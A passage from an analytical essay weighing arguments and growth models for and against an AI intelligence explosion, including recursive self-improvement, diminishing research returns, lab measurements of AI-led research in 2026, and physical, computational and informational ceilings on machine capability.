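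Yudkowsky compares the question to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first human-made reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If *k* had stayed below 1, the count would have levelled off. For a self-improving machine, the corresponding number is the ratio of each gain in intelligence to the one before. The table starts with a gain of 10% and compounds it with all the later ones.

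| Each gain as a share of the previous gain | Final intelligence, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 times |
| 90% | 2.65 times |
| 99% | about 17,000 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out superintelligence, and how quickly returns diminish matters far more than whether they do. If each gain is 99% as large as the last, the proportionality thesis is false, but the machines still end up thousands of times as intelligent, on a scale where such ratios are meaningful.

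Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities. If most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain, self-improvement yields little, and a million copies of von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. If machines resemble the human economy, which reinvests its discoveries and grows at a roughly steady rate, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. He argues for the third possibility, a much faster intelligence explosion. The people who invented farming, science and computers could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but a machine could use its discoveries to make itself larger and faster.

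That difference is a good reason not to treat past economic growth as an upper limit. But we can't infer the size of the returns from it, because a machine that can rewrite its own software might still run out of large improvements quickly.

### The speed explosion

Solomonoff's version needs no gain in intelligence at all. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years because of the work of human engineers, and that machines as capable as those engineers then take over. After two years, the machines run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

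2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The machines would be 1,024 times as fast about 34 hours before the end of the fourth year, and a million times as fast two minutes before it. Chalmers treats this growth in speed as separate from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. If each round also made the machines 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

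Nobody expects this to happen literally. After ten doublings, the machines would have about 17 hours to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips, and manufacturing can't speed up as much as thinking can. Ord adds that the calculation assumes each doubling takes the same amount of work, whereas each has needed more engineers and more money than the last.

The total time can be finite even if speed does not double with every generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that this is the case if the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the first ten generations take 5.9 years, and the total grows without limit as more are added.

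### Five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He first argues that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth needs very strong evidence, because such growth rarely lasts. In 1960, researchers extrapolated the growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

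Ord's work supplies an answer. People who use such models generally expect the curve to fit for a while, not that anything will become infinite. The curve may cover a very large range of abilities before it fails, but the population example shows that the range can also be small. World population grew by a factor of only 2.5 between 1900 and 1975, from 1.6 billion to 4 billion, and growth on that scale would not produce a superintelligence. Thorstad is right that we need evidence about how long the growth would last.

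Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, drug companies in the United States won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s the figure was below one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad points out that the easy ideas would still be gone if machines replaced human researchers.

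The chip industry also shows why this may not stop an explosion. Progress continued at a steady pace because companies increased their research effort as fast as the problems got harder. A self-improving AI could do the same without hiring anyone, since each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. The growth model below can be used to compare how fast research effort and difficulty grow.

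Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that engineers cannot speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. The forum essay *Why AI may not foom* adds that if an AI's intelligence depends on many different components, improving any one of them may do little to increase it.

This is a strong objection to a thousandfold speedup over a weekend, but a weaker one to a tenfold speedup over several years. People can also redesign the work so that the slow part matters less. Ord points out that research running at ten times its normal speed would bring a decade of progress every year, which would be dangerous even if the pace never increased further.

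His fourth reason is physical constraints. By 2019, the best chips had transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, new factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheated if they used too much power. Many experts expected the doubling of transistor counts to end this decade. These constraints apply mainly to growth that needs better chips. A machine that improves its own software can keep using the chips it has, although software improvements have limits too. Chip performance per dollar has also kept rising.

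Thorstad's last reason bears directly on the scaling thesis. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting while computing power grew exponentially. He also notes that the best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has to say what sort of intelligence they mean, and why a machine with a few thousand times as much of it as a person would have extraordinary powers.

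The linear gains are weak evidence because some measures, such as chess ratings, are already logarithmic. The transistor example is harder to answer, and it refutes the simplest proportional version of the scaling thesis. Supporters of an intelligence explosion can reply that they don't need that version. A 1972 computer had no program for doing research, so extra transistors could not give it more research ability. Once such a program exists, 33 million times the hardware can run up to 33 million times as many copies of it. The amount of labour then grows in proportion to the hardware, but how much progress that labour brings is a further question.

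### The Turing comparison

Chalmers argues that returns would not diminish at first. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, he says, but Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person's led to nothing of importance. A 10% gain in ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs that raise ability by much more than 10%.

Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. His achievement suggests that he was far ahead of the average person in design ability. The machines he designed also could not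 design anything themselves.

The reply succeeds against the example, but it doesn't show that the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence gains soon shrink, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. This seems right, and it is close to Aaronson's case for a fast Einstein.

Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which models a system's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that resistance falls as intelligence rises, citing the regular doubling of computer performance under what he takes to be roughly constant effort. But the chip industry's effort rose enormously,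 which suggests that resistance was increasing.

### A model of the race between effort and difficulty

*Why AI may not foom* divides all the possible improvements to an AI into batches, ordered from easiest to hardest, so that each batch doubles the quality of the AI's software. An AI that has finished one batch works twice as fast on the next. If each batch takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes the same time. Growth slows down if the work more than doubles from one batch to the next, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

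The essay also estimates how fast a machine would improve itself at first. When a machine first matches the world's AI researchers, it should make progress at the rate they do. The essay supposes this happens after 80 years of human research, so the machine improves its software by one eightieth in its first year and needs more than half a century to double it. That was a reasonable guess in 2012. But if better algorithms make AI three times as efficient each year, as several estimates now suggest, efficiency doubles in less than eight months, and the same argument gives a much faster start.

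Economists put the race into an equation. The economist Charles Jones proposed the original in 1995 to describe technological progress by human researchers:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.62 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%.

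Ord explains how recent work adapts this to AI. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of research work that it does with each unit of compute. If AI does all the research, the total labour is the compute *C* multiplied by *A*. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Greater efficiency now has two effects. It makes further progress harder, through β, and it enlarges the workforce, through λ. If compute stays fixed, the growth rate rises with each doubling of efficiency when λ is greater than β, and falls when λ is less than β. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and that the first doubling takes a year:

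| β | Each later doubling takes | Ten doublings, or 1,024 times the efficiency, take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% less time than the last | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | the same time | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 15% more time than the last | 20 years |

In the top row, efficiency would become infinite after about 7.7 years. The bottom row has no explosion, but a thousandfold gain in twenty years would still transform the industry. The three rows are hard to tell apart for the first few doublings.

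In this model, more hardware speeds up progress, but less than proportionally. With λ at 0.7, a thousand times the compute makes progress about 126 times as fast at first. But extra hardware cannot turn a process that slows down into one that keeps speeding up unless someone keeps adding more.

The model assumes that AI can already do research as well as a person. Ord notes that it therefore describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and leaves out growth in intelligence itself. He suggests that it may be a lower bound, since machines could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient. This suggestion assumes that extra labour of a fixed quality can keep producing new ideas, which not everyone accepts.

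### The time that each round takes

Ordinary growth equations treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up further improvement. Ord argues that this makes infinite growth look much easier to achieve than it is. Developers have to train, test and install a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this period the generation time.

Suppose that ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If growth is continuous, ability reaches infinity after one year. If each round of improvement instead takes a full year and adds the square of the current ability, ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. With any fixed generation time, ability stays finite over any finite period, however much each round adds.

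A true singularity, in the mathematical sense, requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the time per round must shrink towards zero quickly enough. The total time is infinite if the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, but finite if it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years. In the second case, almost any improvement per round is enough, as long as the improvements add up without limit. Even gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on would be enough, although they take more than 600 rounds to double ability.

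In practice, a round of self-improvement probably has a minimum length. Ord mentions feedback loops ranging from decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing machines, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains are likely to run out while the rest stays the same.

In Solomonoff's example, computers initially double in speed every two years, with six months spent on manufacturing that nobody can speed up and eighteen months on design work that faster computers can shorten. Ten doublings then take eight years, instead of just under four if all the work could be sped up. After that, computers double in speed about every six months, because design takes hardly any time. Growth accelerates at first and then becomes an ordinary exponential, though much steeper than people could manage. Ord considers a path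 like this plausible, with growth levelling off later as the system approaches some ceiling.

Observers therefore cannot identify a singularity from a few months of data. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue forever without ability reaching infinity on any date, though many people would take it for the start of infinite growth. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

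### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to another part of the standard model, the assumption that labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. This implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it conflicts with the evidence that many copies of a weaker system often can't match a stronger one.

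The alternative model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion without more chips or people requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

However efficient AI becomes, the tasks that people still do limit total research until AI learns to do more of them. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and has unlimited computing power. If the other tasks are strictly necessary, human researchers can concentrate on them, and total research rises tenfold at most. If extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for the rest, as in Tadepalli's main estimate, the maximum increase is about 370-fold.

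If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The artificial workforce learns new jobs but doesn't grow, and a workforce of fixed size cannot sustain the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli then estimates both returns. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the 1 needed for an intelligence explosion. The return for capability was 3.45. Since the lower return limits overall progress, efficiency is probably the bottleneck.

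Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and an explosion happened in 49% of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, and only capability was too slow in 7%. As the paper makes clear, the 49% is not a forecast, because it depends on the chosen ranges as well as on the model. But it shows that current data are not enough to settle the question.

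Earlier estimates of the return on software research support the same conclusion. The central values are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language model estimate has an interval entirely above 1.

The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion. The work on scale-dependent algorithms matters here because the gains that come from larger training runs would largely stop if the supply of chips were fixed. Tadepalli's sources include an estimate of just 9% a year for gains that don't depend on scale. Used alone, that estimate would put the return on efficiency at about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. The small experiments behind it may have missed a lot, but this is probably the strongest empirical argument against an explosion driven by software alone.

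The capability estimate has different weaknesses. It relies on METR's time horizons and on the lengths of 96 test tasks. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Real research is unlikely to fit this assumption, since choosing a good question may take a person an hour and still be beyond an AI that can complete day-long programming tasks. Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, and it treats superhuman judgement only as greater efficiency. Both simplifications could hide a route to an intelligence explosion.

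### Whether research needs more chips for experiments

The largest omission, as Tadepalli acknowledges, is the computing power needed for experiments. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so if a laboratory had a million artificial researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. Running the artificial researchers would also take up chips that could otherwise be used for experiments.

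Some people expect better researchers to need fewer chips, because they could choose more promising experiments, run smaller ones, and learn more from each result. Others think small experiments are a poor guide to what works in the largest models. The results on scale-dependent algorithms support this second view, since a laboratory that could run only small experiments might have underrated the transformer.

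The answer depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Suppose labour grows a thousandfold while computing power for experiments stays the same. If every idea needs a fixed number of experiments, research output does not rise. If labour and experiments are equally important and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, output might grow with the square root of labour, or about 32-fold. If either can fully replace the other, output grows about 500-fold.

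In the middle case, output grows with the square root of labour, so each doubling of efficiency adds only half as much to research effort, and an explosion requires λ/2 to exceed β. Tadepalli's return of 1.07 would then fall to about 0.5, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion, assuming that computing power for experiments grew as fast as research staff in the past. If computing power grew faster than staff, the return would be lower still.

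Evidence on whether research labour can substitute for chips is poor. Tadepalli cites estimates by Whitfill and Wu that range from no substitution to easy substitution. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues adds only a little, because poor judgement limited their agents before a shortage of chips could. If later models have better judgement, chips may become the limit. An intelligence explosion that requires more chips is still possible, but it would have to include building factories and power stations, and each round of improvement would take much longer.

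### What developers measured in 2026

By 2026, people no longer had to rely only on historical trends, because AI was doing part of the research at the companies that build it. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the strength of the feedback with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. For example, if a 1% improvement in AI raised research output by 0.5%, and each 1% of extra output improved the next AI by 0.8%, the original improvement would lead to a further 0.4% improvement, and the feedback would die out. This approach needs fewer assumptions about how research works than Tadepalli's does, but it needs better data than developers have published.

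The most detailed figures so far come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). The company divided its AI research into 378 categories, weighted them by the time staff spend on them, and rated how far AI had automated each one. It reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% six months earlier.

The 26% figure is easy to overinterpret. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models and published totals without the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check them. Even if the 26% were fully automated, unlimited computing power for those tasks would multiply total research by at most 1.35 if the remaining tasks are strictly necessary. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about substitution, the maximum would be about 2.2.

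The change over six months is more informative than the level. The share of work that people lead fell by about a quarter. Tadepalli's baseline, in which hardware and software both improve, implies that the share of work only people can do falls by about 72% over the same period. The two shares are defined differently, and a company may be slow to hand over work that its models can already do. Still, the gap is a reason to suspect that time horizons exaggerate how quickly AI is taking over research.

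*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026. This shows AI has become a normal part of the work, but not how much faster the work goes. If engineers now spend their days reviewing code instead of writing it, Claude's share of the code could approach 100% while research speeds up only modestly.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements itself. The announcement is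 evidence that the feedback loop has begun. To learn whether the loop can sustain itself, we would need to know how much each model reduces the compute and human effort needed to develop the next.

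## Limits that extra computing power does not remove

Even if AI did all of its own research, its abilities would stop growing at some point. Whether that leaves much room for superintelligence depends on how far that point is above human ability. The limits come from physics, the mathematics of hard problems, a shortage of information, and the theory of learning, and they lie at very different levels.

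### Heat, distance and energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always costs energy. Erasing one bit releases at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2

joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so when it gives 0, three different pairs of inputs could be responsible, and the chip no longer records which it was.

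Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for switching a single gate at between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's bound. Moving data takes more energy than calculating. By the paper's figures, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as doing one arithmetic operation with it. Engineers can reduce the energy used to move data by shortening the wires and using each number many times per fetch.

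The bound could still matter within decades. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) considers a processor in which every transistor discards a bit at every step. That processor would use only about a thousand times the minimum energy, and it would reach the limit in under 18 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as it did from 1946 to 2009. Under less pessimistic assumptions, it could take up to 60 years. The only way around the bound is reversible computing, in which the machine can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs and so never has to erase anything. No known law of classical physics sets a minimum energy for such a machine, but engineers have so far used the idea only for modest energy savings.

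Landauer's bound on the energy efficiency of computing is far above the human level. At room temperature, the 20 watts that run a brain would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If the brain's neurons exchange 10¹⁵ signals a second, a rough but common estimate, the bound allows several million erasures per signal.

The speed of light sets another limit, because the parts of a mind have to communicate. By Bostrom's figure, signals can travel about two million times as fast in a computer as in a brain, so a computer 300 km across would have the same internal delays as a brain 15 cm across. A computer that thought a thousand times as fast as a brain, with its delays shortened in proportion, could be only 300 metres across. This is about the size of a large data centre, so speed and size may begin to conflict fairly soon. But a mind of that size and speed would still be far more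 capable than a person, and its designers could let distant parts work more independently.

Energy supply limits how long growth can continue at today's rates. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Investment in computing hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and anything growing at that rate multiplies by 20 trillion in about 33 years. Beyond the solar system, growth would be much slower. According to Ord, the resources within reach of an expanding civilisation grow only with the cube of time. After expanding at a steady speed for a thousand years, a civilisation would need another 260 years to double the volume of space it occupied.

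### Problems that outgrow the hardware

For many problems, the work needed grows much faster than the size of the problem. A standard example is 3-SAT, which starts with a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies the whole list. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second could get through every choice for 60 variables in about a second. A computer a trillion times as fast could handle only 100 variables in that time, because a trillion is about 2⁴⁰.

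Some methods are much faster than checking every choice, but computer scientists long assumed that their running time must still grow exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, states this for 3-SAT, and hundreds of other results rely on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats it as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two companies "claim to refute" it.

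If the proofs are right, the time needed still grows almost exponentially, as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) according to Aaronson (2026). The divisor √log *n* makes the new method faster, but it grows very slowly. To double it, *n* must be raised to the fourth power, for example from a thousand variables to a trillion. Brunner and colleagues show that if a weaker conjecture from 1990 is true, most of the limits derived from the old hypothesis still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

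The new methods also seem to have no practical use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best existing ones. He finds that even with his improvements, the problem would need far more than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, and that no method built the same way could win below about that number. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin produced the paper within days of the announcement, using Anthropic's own models for much of the work, so others have had little time to check it. The episode does show that some supposed limits on computation are only conjectures, and that machines may be able to overturn them.

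The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely even if someone builds a strong AI, partly because of the complexity of the problem. In passages that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam notes that computational chemistry is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. He suspects that designing minds is hard in the same way. Suppose it takes *x*² units of work to design a mind of intelligence *x*. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do two units of work, enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. The new mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

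Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. Naam's calculation assumes that the designer of each new mind starts from scratch. If Naam means only that each improvement takes more effort than the last, he is describing diminishing returns, which can slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it short of superintelligence. His model also holds computing power fixed, although an intelligent machine might well acquire more.

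Gwern's broader reply is that complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to solve the worst possible case exactly, which people seldom need to do. By 2007, for example, programs for the travelling salesman problem had found a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's towns and cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst ones. Gwern cites a program that solved an airport planning problem with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million conditions of the same general kind as those in 3-SAT, although checking every combination of choices would be hopeless for even a few hundred variables.

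Language models get around a similar explosion of possibilities every time they answer a question. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 500 words. No computer could compare them all, so a model chooses a few plausible words at a time. The result is often good, though nobody can prove that it is the best. Heylighen uses the calculation to argue, correctly, that no machine could pursue a single goal by working through every possible plan, but a machine would not need to do that to be useful or dangerous.

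Small advantages can also have large effects when rivals compete. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. A delivery company with a profit margin of only a few per cent would gain a serious advantage if better routes cut its costs by 1% or 2%. So a machine can defeat its rivals without solving much larger problems than they can.

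This reply is weaker where only an exact answer will do. Many messages are encrypted with a 256-bit key, and a key with even one wrong bit will not decrypt them. With a trillion times the computing power, guessing a 256-bit key would be as hard as guessing a 216-bit key is now, which is still hopeless. But Gwern points out that intelligence agencies rarely attack encryption by guessing keys. They intercept computers in the post, obtain keys through legal orders or break-ins, and exploit mistakes in the software. A problem that no machine can solve therefore limits an intelligent opponent only if there is no other way to get the same result.

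A complexity researcher who posts as lazygraduatestudent partly disagrees with Gwern. The researcher accepts the familiar exceptions but thinks some problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, possibly including the prediction of chaotic systems. The obstacle there is mostly a lack of information.

### Chaos and experiments

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its present state grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once an error has grown to 32 times its original size. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is good for ten days. If instruments became a thousand times as precise, the error would need about ten more doublings to reach the same size, which would add about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement in precision would add only about 20 days more.

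The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in precision would therefore extend the forecast by less than the last, and no instruments could make detailed forecasts possible beyond a few weeks. Human forecasters can already predict the weather about ten days ahead, so this limit is only a few times what people have achieved. More computing power improves forecasts until the calculation is about as accurate as the measurements, but helps very little after that.

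Unpredictable systems can still be controllable. Gwern repeats a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. A person can balance a broom on one hand by constantly correcting it, without knowing where it will lean in a minute. A faster machine could make more corrections each second, so speed might be more useful than foresight. This only works if the machine can influence the system, and nobody yet knows how to steer some systems, such as hurricanes.

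Heylighen argues that similar limits apply to most decisions people care about. He accepts that computing power greatly improves performance in chess, coding and proving theorems. But what happens to people, markets and societies also depends on events that nobody has recorded, so he expects further reasoning ability to bring diminishing returns in those areas. A machine might learn from crime statistics roughly when and where crimes are likely, but it could not predict who will commit one and exactly when, because nobody has reliable data on the feelings and circumstances that would decide it.

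Heylighen applies the same argument to scientific knowledge. Language models learned quickly because people had spent millennia observing the world and condensing what they found into concepts and laws. He says that models have now absorbed most of what people have written, and that a machine cannot learn much about the outside world by rewriting its own program.

The obvious reply is that a better reasoner can learn more from the same data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and some looked for an undiscovered planet to explain it. In 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity, without new measurements of Mercury. Heylighen accepts part of this reply, since he thinks neural networks may find patterns that people have missed, such as the molecular causes of different cancers. Nobody knows how many such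 discoveries could still be made from existing data, so we cannot tell from his argument whether returns will diminish soon or only after machines have far surpassed us.

Some questions need new experiments, and cleverness can reduce the number of experiments only so far. Suppose one of 1,024 chemicals causes a disease that takes a year to appear in mice. A straightforward study would give each chemical to a separate group of mice, which would require about a thousand groups. A cleverer scientist could use only ten groups by numbering the chemicals from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. The first group gets every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second gets every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the chemicals do not interact, the pattern of healthy and sick groups gives the number of the harmful one.

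The better design cuts the number of groups a hundredfold. No reasoner, however intelligent, could always find the answer with nine groups, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Both studies take a year. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that the physical world runs in real time, so a machine has to wait for any experiment it cannot simulate precisely enough. They give living organisms and economies as examples. A good simulation would remove the wait, but researchers need experiments to learn whether a simulation is good.

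Heylighen goes further, claiming that no AI could gather the necessary data by itself, however much computing power it had, and that people will have to gather it with the help of machines. This seems too strong as a permanent limit. An AI that could operate laboratory equipment or pay people to run experiments could also collect data, and could run many experiments at once. It would face the same delays as human scientists, but it would not be limited to what people have already written.

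### The best possible learner

AIXI, the incomputable agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, shows how much a learner could do with the evidence it has. It starts by considering every computable world, giving more weight to simpler ones. After each observation, it discards or reduces the weight of the worlds that predicted something else. It experiments when the result is likely to be useful later, and stops once it is sure enough.

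If the world follows fixed rules that a program of *K* bits can describe, such a learner makes at most *K* mistakes when predicting a series of yes-or-no events, however long the series is. Each possible world gets the same weight as in the Legg–Hutter score, 2^(−*K*) for a program of *K* bits, and all the weights add up to at most 1. The learner predicts the answer given by the worlds with more of the remaining weight. When it is wrong, it discards those worlds, and with them at least half of the remaining weight. After *m* mistakes, at most 2^(−*m*) is left. But the true world's predictions are always correct, so its weight of 2^(−*K*) always remains, and *m* cannot be greater than *K*. For a world whose program is 100 bits long, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes.

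This supports the view that better reasoners could get much more out of the same data, at least where short rules explain a great deal. The laws of physics may be like this, but the details of a particular society include many accidents of history that no short program would produce. Even the ideal learner can learn about those accidents only by observing them. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI gets the highest reward on average across worlds, under its own initial weights, but not in every world.

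AIXI also assumes unlimited computing power. A real machine that imitated it by testing every program up to a given length would face the exponential search that Pinker described, because each extra bit of length doubles the work. Genewein and colleagues say that the resources needed by such brute-force versions grow very rapidly for steady gains in intelligence, and that even more sophisticated approximations remain impractical.

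The original theory also places AIXI outside the world it studies. Because no computer can run AIXI, it does not appear in any of the computable worlds it considers, so it cannot represent the possibility of someone damaging or modifying the machine it runs on. It also cannot properly reason about another AIXI, which is missing from those worlds too. According to Genewein and colleagues, a recent extension of the theory addresses both problems.

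AIXI marks the top of the scale, but the theory does not show where people fall on it, how close a physical machine can come to the top, or where neural networks will stop improving. Genewein and colleagues see some grounds for optimism about today's methods. A model that learns to predict text also learns to compress it, and very good compression of varied data resembles AIXI's search for short programs. Developers could then add planning to the predictor. Genewein and colleagues describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive, and point out that today's models are still poor at continual learning and robust planning.

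### Ord's ceilings

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end an intelligence explosion:

- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner has to experiment, and would lose a game in which its opponent starts with a large enough advantage.
- Resources: the solar system has only one star, so a mind that needed the energy of a galaxy would have to wait a very long time.
- The type of hardware: the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
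- The type of algorithm: the best possible neural network may make much poorer use of the same chips than some other design.
- Training data: people leave a lot of what they know unwritten, and a machine may be unable to learn some skills without it.
- The starting point: the AI that begins the process may have weaknesses that stop it before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

Ord thinks growth in an intelligence explosion might stop well below the highest of these ceilings. People who write about intelligence explosions often assume that growth would reach that ceiling, and therefore describe the result as perfectly rational or all-knowing. But much recent progress has come from training models on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Where nothing can check the answer reliably, Ord suggests, performance may level off even with unlimited effective compute.

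A ceiling may also be hard to see in advance. One of the standard equations for growth that levels off is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* × (1 − *A*/*A*\*),

where *A* is ability, *k* is the initial growth rate and *A*\* is the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level. When ability has risen a hundredfold, growth is still running at 90% of its original rate, and it falls to half only when ability reaches 500 times the starting level. An observer with noisy data could watch ability double six times and see no clear sign of a limit.

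How capable machines become before an intelligence explosion stops may also depend on where it starts. Every explosion might end with equally capable machines if the limits of physics or of intelligence itself stopped it. But if the limit came from the type of algorithm, the training data or the first AI, two laboratories that started from different designs could end with machines of very different capability.

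## Consequences claimed for civilisation's long-run future

People draw different conclusions about civilisation's future from the growth of computing power. Some expect machines to rule or destroy us, while others expect a burst of discoveries or a slow change like the spread of electricity. They disagree about how capable machines will become, what goals the machines and their owners will have, who will have access to the machines, and whether greater ability brings greater power.

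### Machines that decide humanity's fate

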